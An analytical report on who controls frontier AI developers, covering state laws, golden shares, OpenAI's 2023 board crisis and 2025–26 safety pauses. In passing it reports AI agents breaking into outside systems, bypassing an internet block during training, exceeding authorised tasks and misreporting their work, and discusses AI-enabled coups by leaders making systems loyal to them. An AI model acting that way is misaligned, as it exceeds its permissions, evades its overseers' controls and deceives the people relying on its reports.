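|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework and reports of critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Whether to release a model |
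| California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026 | Safeguards for users, who can sue if a violation injures them | AI products other than companion chatbots |
| The EU's AI Act | Documents, access for testing, safety measures and withdrawal from the EU market | Sales elsewhere |
| The White House accord of September 2026 | Nothing, because it is voluntary | Whether to keep its promises |

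California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the frontier law. A model that brings in $20 billion a year earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. The penalty would hardly deter a developer that had decided to break the law, but the reports could give the attorney general evidence for a larger case.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At SpaceX's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, 3% of annual turnover would be about $1.75 billion. The Commission's powers apply to models that companies put on the European market. They may not cover a model that a developer in California keeps for its own use, which is the situation that most worries people who fear an AI-enabled coup.

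Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, signed the White House accord, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. At SpaceX, Musk can replace the directors who would sit on any such committee. An auditor the company can dismiss has a similar weakness. Illinois has passed an audit law, and a company cannot drop a legal requirement after an unwelcome result.

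An audit would also need to cover the company's computing records, because testing a finished model would not reveal how insiders were using a more capable model.

### Government stakes and golden shares

Some governments prefer to own part of a company rather than regulate it from outside. In June 2026, Mint reported that OpenAI was in talks with the Trump administration about a government stake. Neither side had disclosed the terms.

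Ordinary shares would give the government money but little control, because only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint the company's directors. A 10% stake would have been worth about $85 billion at the March valuation. Taxpayers would share in the wealth from AI, as Thomas wants, but officials deciding whether to halt a model would have the same financial reason as the Foundation to let it go ahead.

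A golden share, a single share that carries a veto over certain decisions, avoids that conflict because it need not entitle its owner to any profits. The British government kept golden shares in companies such as Rolls-Royce when it privatised them in the 1980s, mainly to prevent foreign takeovers. The American government obtained one in U.S. Steel in June 2025, when it approved the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan. According to press reports that September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the administration invoked its rights.

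A golden share in an AI developer could let its holder veto a sale of the company, a weakening of its safety committee or the release of a model. A veto over releases alone would leave the developer free to train a dangerous system and use it privately. A veto that also covered training and internal use would close that gap, but would involve officials in the company's daily work.

A veto lets a government stop a company from acting but does not let the government give orders. Officials could still use the veto to bargain, for example by blocking a harmless model until the developer agreed to build them a surveillance system.

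### Abuse, expertise and speed

That danger is the most serious objection to giving states more power over AI. Amodei considers several kinds of government more likely than AI companies to use AI to seize power. A president who can halt a model for any reason can also punish a company for supporting his opponents.

The danger of abuse depends on how much discretion officials have. A statute that lists the grounds for halting a model and lets the developer appeal to a court is harder to abuse than an unconditional veto. Dividing powers among several governments also helps. A developer that the US federal government favoured would still have to deal with California and the European Commission, and neither of them could make it build anything.

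Officials may also understand frontier models less well than the people who build them. They might misread the tests and halt a safe model or approve a dangerous one. But Anthropic's trustees and most of OpenAI's directors face the same difficulty, and a regulator can at least compel answers and hire specialists whose jobs do not depend on the company. The regulator would still rely heavily on the developer's evidence, since nobody else knows an unreleased model as well.

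Law is slow. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and California's attorney general sued four months later. The effect of such delays depends on who has to act first. If a regulator must step in to stop a release, people can use the model while the regulator decides. Requiring permission before release would prevent this, but a 90-day review would delay every safe and useful model by 90 days, and a developer in another country might use the time to catch up. California and the EU have both chosen not to require permission, so delay currently favours the developer.

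Developers can also try to change the rules. The AI industry spent about $79 million on 68 congressional contests in the 2026 midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Public Warning*. Igor Volsky, who campaigns for a wealth tax, said that "guardrails won't hold if the people they're meant to restrain have unlimited resources". Each of Anthropic's founders sold about $280 million of shares at the listing, more than three times what the industry spent on those contests. A statute is therefore less secure than it looks, but elected politicians would have to vote publicly to repeal it, whereas founders and employees could vote privately to weaken a trust.

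### How legal limits fit with private control

None of these limits requires a developer to change its share structure. An order to withdraw a model would bind Musk at SpaceX, the Foundation's directors at OpenAI, and both the trust and the founders at Anthropic. OpenAI already combines a special control structure with legal limits, since its nonprofit appoints the directors and California's attorney general can go to court over the conditions he negotiated.

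Legal limits can make private control more useful for safety. Suppose two developers have equally risky models, each worth $20 billion in sales over the next year. If one founder waits alone out of caution, she may lose most of those sales to her rival without making anyone safer. If the law makes both wait, she loses much less, and the public gets the delay. No voting structure at her own company could achieve this, because it would not bind her rival.

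Who controls the company still matters for any decision the law leaves to it, which for now includes almost every release. It also affects how well regulation works, because a controller who resents oversight can contest every request for documents and report only what the law requires, while directors who want the rules to succeed may tell a regulator about a problem before anyone asks. But a supporter of founder control could accept all the EU's powers, since they don't require founders to give up any votes, and Musk is already subject to them wherever xAI sells its models in Europe.

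## Whether a board can remove a chief executive whom staff and investors support

As long as the law leaves almost every release decision to the developer, the board is usually the last body that can overrule a chief executive. OpenAI's board used that power when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Nobody has seriously disputed its right to do so, but he was reinstated within five days.

### Five days in November

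On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman would leave as chief executive and director because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The statement gave no examples. Four directors remained: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. They ran the nonprofit that governed all of OpenAI's activities, so no investor had a vote on their decision. All but Sutskever were independent directors, who held no equity in the company.

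The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and said it anticipated a seamless transition. It also removed Greg Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president. He quit the same day. Three more people left that night, including Jakub Pachocki, then director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

Murati instead tried to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch, but he was also unwilling to defend its decision. He threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

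By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and Brockman, and it promised jobs to the rest of the staff. Hundreds of employees threatened to quit, as Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) recounts. According to press reports at the time, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter making this threat. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed it.

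On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

### What the directors, the review and the witnesses say

The dates, the board's statement and the change of directors are well documented. People still disagree about why the board acted and whether it was right.

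The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI's summary of the review, released in March 2024, says the lawyers interviewed dozens of witnesses and examined more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require it to dismiss him.

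The summary comes from an interested party. OpenAI (2023) disclosed that Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of Altman's return, oversaw the review. OpenAI did not publish the full report, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached their conclusions. Some findings are more believable because they did not suit the new board, such as the finding that the old board's public statement had described its reasons accurately.

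The former directors gave more detail under oath when Musk's lawsuit went to trial in 2026. Toner testified that no single event had caused Altman's dismissal. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk-OpenAI feud* reported that McCauley said the directors had little confidence they were getting the information they needed. Sutskever had spent about a year collecting evidence and had written the board a document that he said ran to 52 pages, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. In it, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

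Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy and called his removal an "incredible betrayal" (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Musk lost because he sued too late, so the jury did not settle who was right.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had never demanded Altman's reinstatement. McCauley recalled that Nadella had wanted to put things back as they were, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*. Both could be telling the truth, since an investor that offers to hire the whole staff can put pressure on a board without demanding anything.

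The review's conclusion about safety is harder to assess. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the directors, according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Part-time directors learn about most models from the chief executive, so they can't judge whether a release is safe if they can't believe him.

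But none of this testimony shows that the board dismissed Altman to stop a particular model, so it is uncertain whether staff would have resisted as strongly if the directors had kept him and asked only for a release to be delayed.

### Money and talent against a board without shareholders

Some people have concluded that a nonprofit board cannot stand up to the people who supply a company's money and skills. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, gives the fullest version of this argument. It takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe how public companies gradually drop their social commitments. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by, for example, polluting more. Shareholders each have too few votes to feel responsible for the result, so they sell.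 Boards that want to avoid such a takeover pollute more before anyone bids.

Hart and Zingales suggested dual-class shares as one defence. The Harvard chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against ordinary shareholders when the main threat was "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a share of the company's future profits and can cripple it by leaving.

OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake that weekend because they had been expecting to sell some of their shares to outside investors. After the dismissal, investors began to pull out and considered valuing the company's equity at nothing. Once Altman was back, the sale went ahead, and the investment firm Thrive Capital completed it in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $1 million at the earlier price were worth about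 $2.8 million.

Microsoft had even more power over OpenAI, because it supplied computing as well as money. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

Even directors who cared only about the mission had a reason to give in. If they had refused and 700 people had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would still have controlled OpenAI, but with few people left to build anything. Altman and his researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit could stop them. Sutskever said he had backed Altman's return because he felt that otherwise "the company would be destroyed". By May 2026 Sutskever's stake was worth about $7 billion, so the decision also protected his fortune, although that does not prove money was his motive.

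Roberto Tallarita concluded from the episode that corporate governance alone cannot keep AI safe. His *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) draws five lessons and a "dire warning" from the turmoil. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports his view that once an AI system is uncontrollable, it will be too late for even a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". He thinks better governance can help for a while but that governments will have to take over. McCauley, who had served on OpenAI's board, similarly testified that the failure of the company's internal controls was a reason for stronger regulation, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

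The Harvard chapter considers tying employees' pay to safety. A company could give them more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if it had an accident. But whoever measured safety would have great influence over everyone's pay. Employees usually receive the shares in such schemes after about three years, and some dangers may take much longer to appear.

The chapter presents its account of the staff's motives as speculation. People who sign a letter to get their boss back may also like him, believe in his plans or be angry that nobody has told them why he left.

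### A board that had not prepared

This particular board also handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. Nadella, whose company had invested about $13 billion, called the episode "amateur city" and testified that the board never explained to him what Altman had done.

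The directors may have feared that any warning would give Altman time to organise his supporters, but they could still have made sure that Murati would support them. She and Sutskever had discussed Altman's behaviour for a long time, and she testified that he had deceived and undermined her. But she wanted him to stay as chief executive, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification. After dismissing him, the remaining directors talked to Anthropic about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leaders. They were looking for a permanent leader at a time when few people would want the job.

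A better explanation of Altman's firing might not have saved OpenAI's directors, though. Murati and Sutskever knew more about the complaints against him than almost anyone, but both eventually supported his return because they thought the company was about to collapse.

The employees' fear depended partly on what they expected their colleagues to do. Suppose an employee believes her shares will be worth $2 million if most of her colleagues stay under a new chief executive and nothing if most of them leave. She might prefer the new chief executive and still sign the letter once 400 others have signed, because OpenAI now seems likely to survive only if Altman returns. Microsoft's offer made signing safer, since she would have a job whatever happened. A good explanation helps most in the first few hours of a process like this, and by Monday the directors could have lost even if they had published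 all 52 pages.

The board's mistakes clearly made it easier for Altman to return. One episode cannot show whether a better-prepared board would have kept him out, because the staff's shares and Microsoft's computing power would have mattered just as much.

### Staff as a check on the board

Altman's supporters can describe the same events as a success because, in their view, the people who knew the company best stopped four board members who had nearly destroyed a valuable business without explaining why. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) likened the revolt to "informal unionization without the actual union" and warned that it could encourage employees elsewhere to defy unpopular boards.

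Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School also distrust boards like OpenAI's, but on investors' behalf. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) reports that they object to a company letting such guardians decide how much of its investors' profit to give up for its mission. They found only one earlier example, at the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it. According to the abstract on LexBlog, they say the guardians there hurt investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. If Fried and Reiter are right, a board that nobody elected needs some outside check, and in 2023 only the staff and Microsoft could provide one.

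Staff can also check executives. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Brockman gave in to employees in a 2026 dispute recorded in internal messages.

But staff are an unreliable safeguard against a dangerous release. In 2023 the employees' financial interests favoured the chief executive, and a rival employer had promised to hire them all. Employees who wanted to delay a profitable model would be threatening the value of their own shares, and an employer eager to release a similar model would have little reason to hire them as a group. They would also need to know about the danger, which might appear only in one team's test results. Even if they knew, they may find it much harder to unite over a disputed technical risk than behind a popular leader.

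### If the chief executive had held the votes

Altman had no voting control in 2023, so he needed staff and investors to change the directors' minds. A founder with most of the votes would not have needed anyone's help. Altman's reliance on others gave the directors at least a few days in which they might have won.

| Company | Whether the board can dismiss the chief executive | How the chief executive could regain the job |
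|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Only if Musk agrees, because he controls the Class B votes | He would never lose it |
| Meta | Yes | Zuckerberg could elect new directors |
| Anthropic | Yes, if the trust's directors want it | The founders would probably need employees' votes to overrule the trust |
| OpenAI | Yes | Altman would have to win over the Foundation's directors |

Musk could defeat a motion to dismiss him at SpaceX, so resigning would be one of the few ways anyone inside the company could put pressure on him. Murati could also defeat a motion to dismiss her at Thinking Machines Lab, if the press reports about her extra votes are right.

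Anthropic may have turned the kind of pressure that OpenAI's staff applied in 2023 into a legal right. If thezvi has read Anthropic's filing correctly, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive, employees could then vote to support him instead of risking their jobs by threatening to resign. But a vote with clear rules might also give the trustees more time to make their case than OpenAI's directors had.

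OpenAI's Foundation has the same basic power that the nonprofit had in 2023, but using it could now be riskier because staff and investors own uncapped shares in a far more valuable company. Brockman testified that his stake alone was worth about $30 billion. The directors could reduce the risk by telling a major investor beforehand and having a willing successor ready, but employees would still have just as much money at stake.

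This experience weakens the safety argument for super-voting shares. A founder with 82% of the votes can ignore shareholders who want her to release a model, but her votes would not stop 700 employees from leaving to build it somewhere else. If Altman had been cautious in 2023 and the staff had wanted to move faster, a majority of the votes would have kept him in his job at a company that was losing its researchers. Founders who want the option to delay a release therefore need their staff's agreement as well as votes.

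### If AI does more of the research

Employees had power in 2023 because OpenAI could not replace them. Amodei has written that AI now produces most of the code at major AI companies. But he runs one of those companies, and writing code is only part of research. No developer has yet faced a staff revolt while AI was doing most of its research, so any account of what would happen is an inference.

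Suppose AI does a fraction *a* of a company's work and keeps working when people leave. If 90% of the staff resign, the company can still do

*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*)

of its former work. With no AI, that is 10%. If AI does half the work, it is 55%, and if AI does nine-tenths, it is 91%. A board or founder might give in to avoid losing 90% of the company's output but would probably accept a loss of 9%.

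The calculation assumes that the systems can work without the people who left. If people still have to choose the experiments and check every result, losing 90% of them could cut output by 90%, even if AI wrote all the code. In that case, staff may keep their power for longer than we would expect from the figures on code.

Employees' power to stop a company by leaving could also pass to fewer people before it disappears. If a company could run with only 50 engineers, those 50 could stop it by leaving, but it would cost less to keep them happy. Paying each of them $100 million to stay would cost $5 billion, compared with $70 billion for 700 people. A small group would also find it easier to agree to keep a secret.

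Automation would also weaken the employees' threat by making it riskier for them to leave. In 2023 they could leave safely because Microsoft wanted to hire them. If AI could do their jobs, rival companies would want fewer of them, and the company they left would keep the models.

Automating staff's work would favour whoever has the legal right to give the orders, though people often assume it would favour the chief executive. With enough automation, OpenAI's board could have dismissed Altman, accepted 700 resignations and kept its research going under Shear. At SpaceX, automation would strengthen Musk, who holds most of the votes. The choice of voting structure would therefore matter more.

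This assumes that the AI systems obey the company's lawful leaders. People who fear an AI-enabled coup expect some leaders to try to make the systems loyal to themselves. A chief executive who succeeded could ignore his dismissal as long as the systems kept running.

If a developer replaced its researchers with AI, its computing suppliers would keep their influence for longer than its staff. The company would need more computing, and most developers rent much of theirs. In 2023, Microsoft could threaten OpenAI by hiring its staff or by switching off the servers it used. If AI did the research, the threat to switch off the servers might be enough on its own.

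## Whether controllers have used their freedom for safety

If the safety argument for concentrated control is right, leaders protected from investors should make sacrifices for safety that other leaders would refuse. Frontier developers made enough hard decisions in 2025 and 2026 to allow a first test of this prediction. A decision supports the argument only if it required a sacrifice from the company, a protected controller chose it, and investors would otherwise have stopped it. Few known decisions come close to meeting all three conditions. Anthropic may have given up the most by taking a stand, and it did so before its founders had any special votes.

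### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under usage rules for government customers. That September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic later told a court it had agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Talks broke down in February 2026. On 4 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, notified the company that he had designated it a supply chain risk, which stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

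Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one of them, ruling that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

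Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

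Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, which the company now earns in just over a day. The designation threatened much more revenue, since many businesses that buy Claude also sell to the Pentagon. Anthropic's finance chief told a court in March that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic had reason to make its losses sound large, since it was asking the court for help. Its revenue still grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, according to thezvi.

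Amodei announced the refusal and defended it in public, but the roles of the board and the trust are not publicly known. The founders had no super-voting shares, and the trust's directors did not become a majority until April. So a developer defied its government, at some risk to its revenue, without the protection that supporters of founder control consider necessary.

Investors may not have wanted to stop Anthropic from refusing the Pentagon's terms. The dispute brought the company much favourable attention, and Claude went to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend. Some of the largest investors also held non-voting stock. The case therefore doesn't show what would have happened if most voting shareholders had been determined to accept the terms.

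The refusal also did not prevent the Pentagon from getting AI elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown and said that its contract contained similar limits. If those limits are weaker in practice, Anthropic's refusal mainly changed which company supplied the Pentagon.

People who fear concentrated power can read the dispute in two ways. Anthropic refused to help a government with mass surveillance, as they would hope a private company would. But the appeals court majority worried about the power that made the refusal possible, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Sutskever and Brockman reasoned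 about Musk in much the same way in 2017.

### A promise to pause, withdrawn and then partly restored

In the same month as the breakdown, Anthropic dropped a commitment that could have cost it far more than a Pentagon contract. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, had required it to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. Semafor reported that under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training on its own.

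Kaplan has a point, since a lone pause may only help a less careful rival. But Anthropic knew it had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and it dropped the promise once those rivals were close and keeping it looked likely to hurt the company. Under the earlier policy, the board had to approve changes after consulting the trust. Neither the board nor the trust prevented this change, and there is no public sign that investors demanded it. The company's own leaders decided that the promise was unwise, so super-voting shares would not have protected it.

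Anthropic did slow some of its work that summer. In July it disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. In August it insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and had paused for several weeks the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The two August statements are compatible if the pause covered only a small part of its training, but people who had heard only the first would have thought Anthropic was not slowing down at all.

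Anthropic's prospectus describes two other examples of restraint. The company limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and must have lost some sales as a result. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also chose not to build image and video generators, which it called commercially attractive, so that it could use the computing power for its research and safety priorities. The second decision is weaker evidence, because a company short of computing power might stay out of that market for ordinary business reasons.

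On the day of the listing, Amodei pledged to pace development, Hindustan Times reported. His pledge went further than the February policy because he attached no condition about competitors. But the prospectus that investors had just read was more cautious, according to thezvi. In it, Anthropic indicated that it would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI, which is the work a serious pacing pledge would be most likely to slow.

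If the pledge and the prospectus conflict, the founders will have a lot of influence over which one Anthropic follows. The pledge is the company's first major safety promise since the founders received 50.1% of the vote, and by early December it had not visibly required them to give anything up.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case what could restart. On 7 August OpenAI also disclosed that its forthcoming model, Astra, had done well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety rules.

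On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and released Astra in September.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figure in dollars, but estimated that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour took about 20% as much computing as running them. If Astra were to earn $10 billion in its first year, a two-week delay would postpone about $380 million of that, which is less than 0.05% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March. Investors could tolerate such a delay quite easily, especially if it made another break-in less likely.

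OpenAI was also following rules it had already published. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires it to "halt further development" of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over concerns about cyber capabilities.

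OpenAI continued some training of Astra under stricter controls. Whether this complied with the rule depends on whether OpenAI had by then decided what safeguards were adequate. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August, 11 days after saying Astra might have reached that level, it still described a revision as future work. Even so, a written rule seems to have had some of the effect that supporters of concentrated control expect from a founder's judgement. Managers who had publicly promised to slow down at a stated point would have found it embarrassing to carry on as before.

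In late September OpenAI temporarily halted training of some of its most advanced models, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The Press Trust of India attributed the halt to an agent that bypassed a block on internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that probed government websites.

On 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within bounds and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less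 easily than earlier models, so OpenAI was holding back a model that was better in one way customers would notice.

The sacrifice was still limited, because OpenAI had introduced two other models the week before and said more would follow soon. Customers may also dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a developer that cared only about profit might have made the same choice.

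### Whether OpenAI's management, its safety committee or the Foundation decided

Altman or someone he designates normally decides on releases, with advice from senior staff in a Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can act without its advice, but the board can reverse the leaders' decisions.

The announcements of the August pauses do not name the person who ordered them, and CBS News quotes only Jain on the shelved model. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Kolter would not say whether the safety committee had ever asked for a release to be delayed. Christiano joined the committee less than three weeks before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but the timing alone is no evidence that he influenced the decision.

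Managers most likely decided on the pauses themselves, since the rules let them decide unless somebody intervenes. The committee may still have influenced them, because managers who expect it to object may delay a model before it does. The claim that nonprofit control caused the pauses is therefore unproven, and will probably remain so while the committee's proceedings are confidential.

Some pauses no longer need a decision by top management. OpenAI's monitoring system alerts its safety, security and research teams when a model seems likely to have broken a critical security boundary. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work (Fortune, 2026). This gives ordinary employees more immediate power over a training run than any shareholder has, although their managers can change the procedure.

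Such a procedure also depends on employees being willing to use it. After OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they wrote to the safety committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. They deny being the source of a leak to the press and say they followed the company's working norms. The letter gives one side of a dispute, but if it is right, the committee may hear about fewer dangers than it used to.

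Most OpenAI staff rallied behind the chief executive in 2023, but the letter also mentions that 394 employees have since signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition calling for restraint. Pressure from employees is therefore another possible reason for OpenAI's caution.

The pauses are what supporters of nonprofit control hope to see. But nobody has shown that investors opposed them, so OpenAI may not have needed protection from investors to pause.

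### Founder-controlled companies

Zuckerberg's votes had a clearer effect on Meta shareholders' proposals about children's safety. He controls 61% of the votes, so a proposal he opposes can get at most 39%. If such a proposal gets 20%, just over half of the votes he does not control supported it, yet Meta could still record it as a heavy defeat. These proposals usually ask for a report and do not bind the board even if they pass. Directors would still have found a majority hard to ignore, but Zuckerberg could prevent one.

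The settlement of up to $18 billion in August 2026 suggests that the shareholders had seen a real problem. Most of that dispute concerned social media, but a New Mexico court case also produced evidence about Meta's chatbots. Reuters reported in January 2026 that, according to internal documents, Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned could engage in sexual conversations. Meta accused the state of selecting documents misleadingly and said the documents showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users.

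Zuckerberg has also claimed credit for restraint, saying in September 2026 that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. This is the best example of what defenders of founder control predict, because shareholders cannot remove him and he says he held back a frontier model. But he was also suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, which gave him a reason to present Meta as already careful enough. The strength of the example depends on how long the delay lasted, what it cost Meta and whether other shareholders would have objected.

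The record at xAI is worse. In late December 2025, users of X, xAI's social network, began asking the company's model Grok to edit photographs to make women, and sometimes children, appear undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January it blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok, and authorities in Britain and California had opened investigations.

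CNN reported that Musk had complained at a meeting, before the scandal, about restrictions on Grok's image tools. If that is right, the controller himself had pushed against safeguards. Switching off one feature would have been a small sacrifice for xAI compared with delaying a frontier model, but the company did not stop the abuse until governments intervened. Because this was a known kind of abuse, the episode doesn't show how Musk would treat a model that he believed could kill thousands of people. But it undermines the idea that a founder will be careful simply because investors can't hurry him.

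In February 2025, Google dropped a safety commitment from its AI principles, a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, announced the new principles and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Page and Brin together have enough votes that they could have insisted on keeping the promise, but there is no public sign that they tried. A year later Anthropic, whose founders did not have that voting power, accepted a fight with the Pentagon to keep similar limits.

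### The decisions side by side

| Decision | Cost to the company | Who is known to have decided | Whether voting rights mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | Pentagon work and some contractors' business | Amodei, at least in public | Founders had no special votes |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | None; it avoided a possible cost | The board had to approve | Founders had no special votes |
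| Anthropic pauses some training, summer 2026 | Several weeks on part of its work | Unclear | Founders had no special votes |
| OpenAI pauses training, August 2026 | Two weeks or more, and extra computing | Probably management | Investors could not elect directors, but may not have objected |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | As in August |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Sales of one model, with others available | Probably management | As in August |
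| Meta resists child-safety proposals | Up to $18 billion, in a later settlement | The board, with Zuckerberg's votes | Yes, against the proposals |
| Meta delays a Muse model, 2026 | Unclear | Zuckerberg, by his own account | Unclear |
| xAI leaves Grok's image editing open, 2025–26 | Investigations and lost access to two countries | Musk reportedly opposed restrictions | Nobody could overrule him |
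| Google drops its weapons and surveillance promise, 2025 | None; it gained possible customers | Hassabis and Manyika announced it | Page and Brin did not visibly use theirs |

Meta is the only case in which a controller's votes clearly shaped events, and they helped him resist people asking for more attention to safety. But shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a model, so a founder's votes could protect a cautious decision even if the founder never cast them, and the table would not show that effect.

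### Other reasons to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down after their models broke into other organisations' systems. By then they faced bad publicity, possible lawsuits and questions from officials. They were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in could have damaged a listing more than a delay of a few weeks would have. Investors who cared only about money might have asked for the same pauses.

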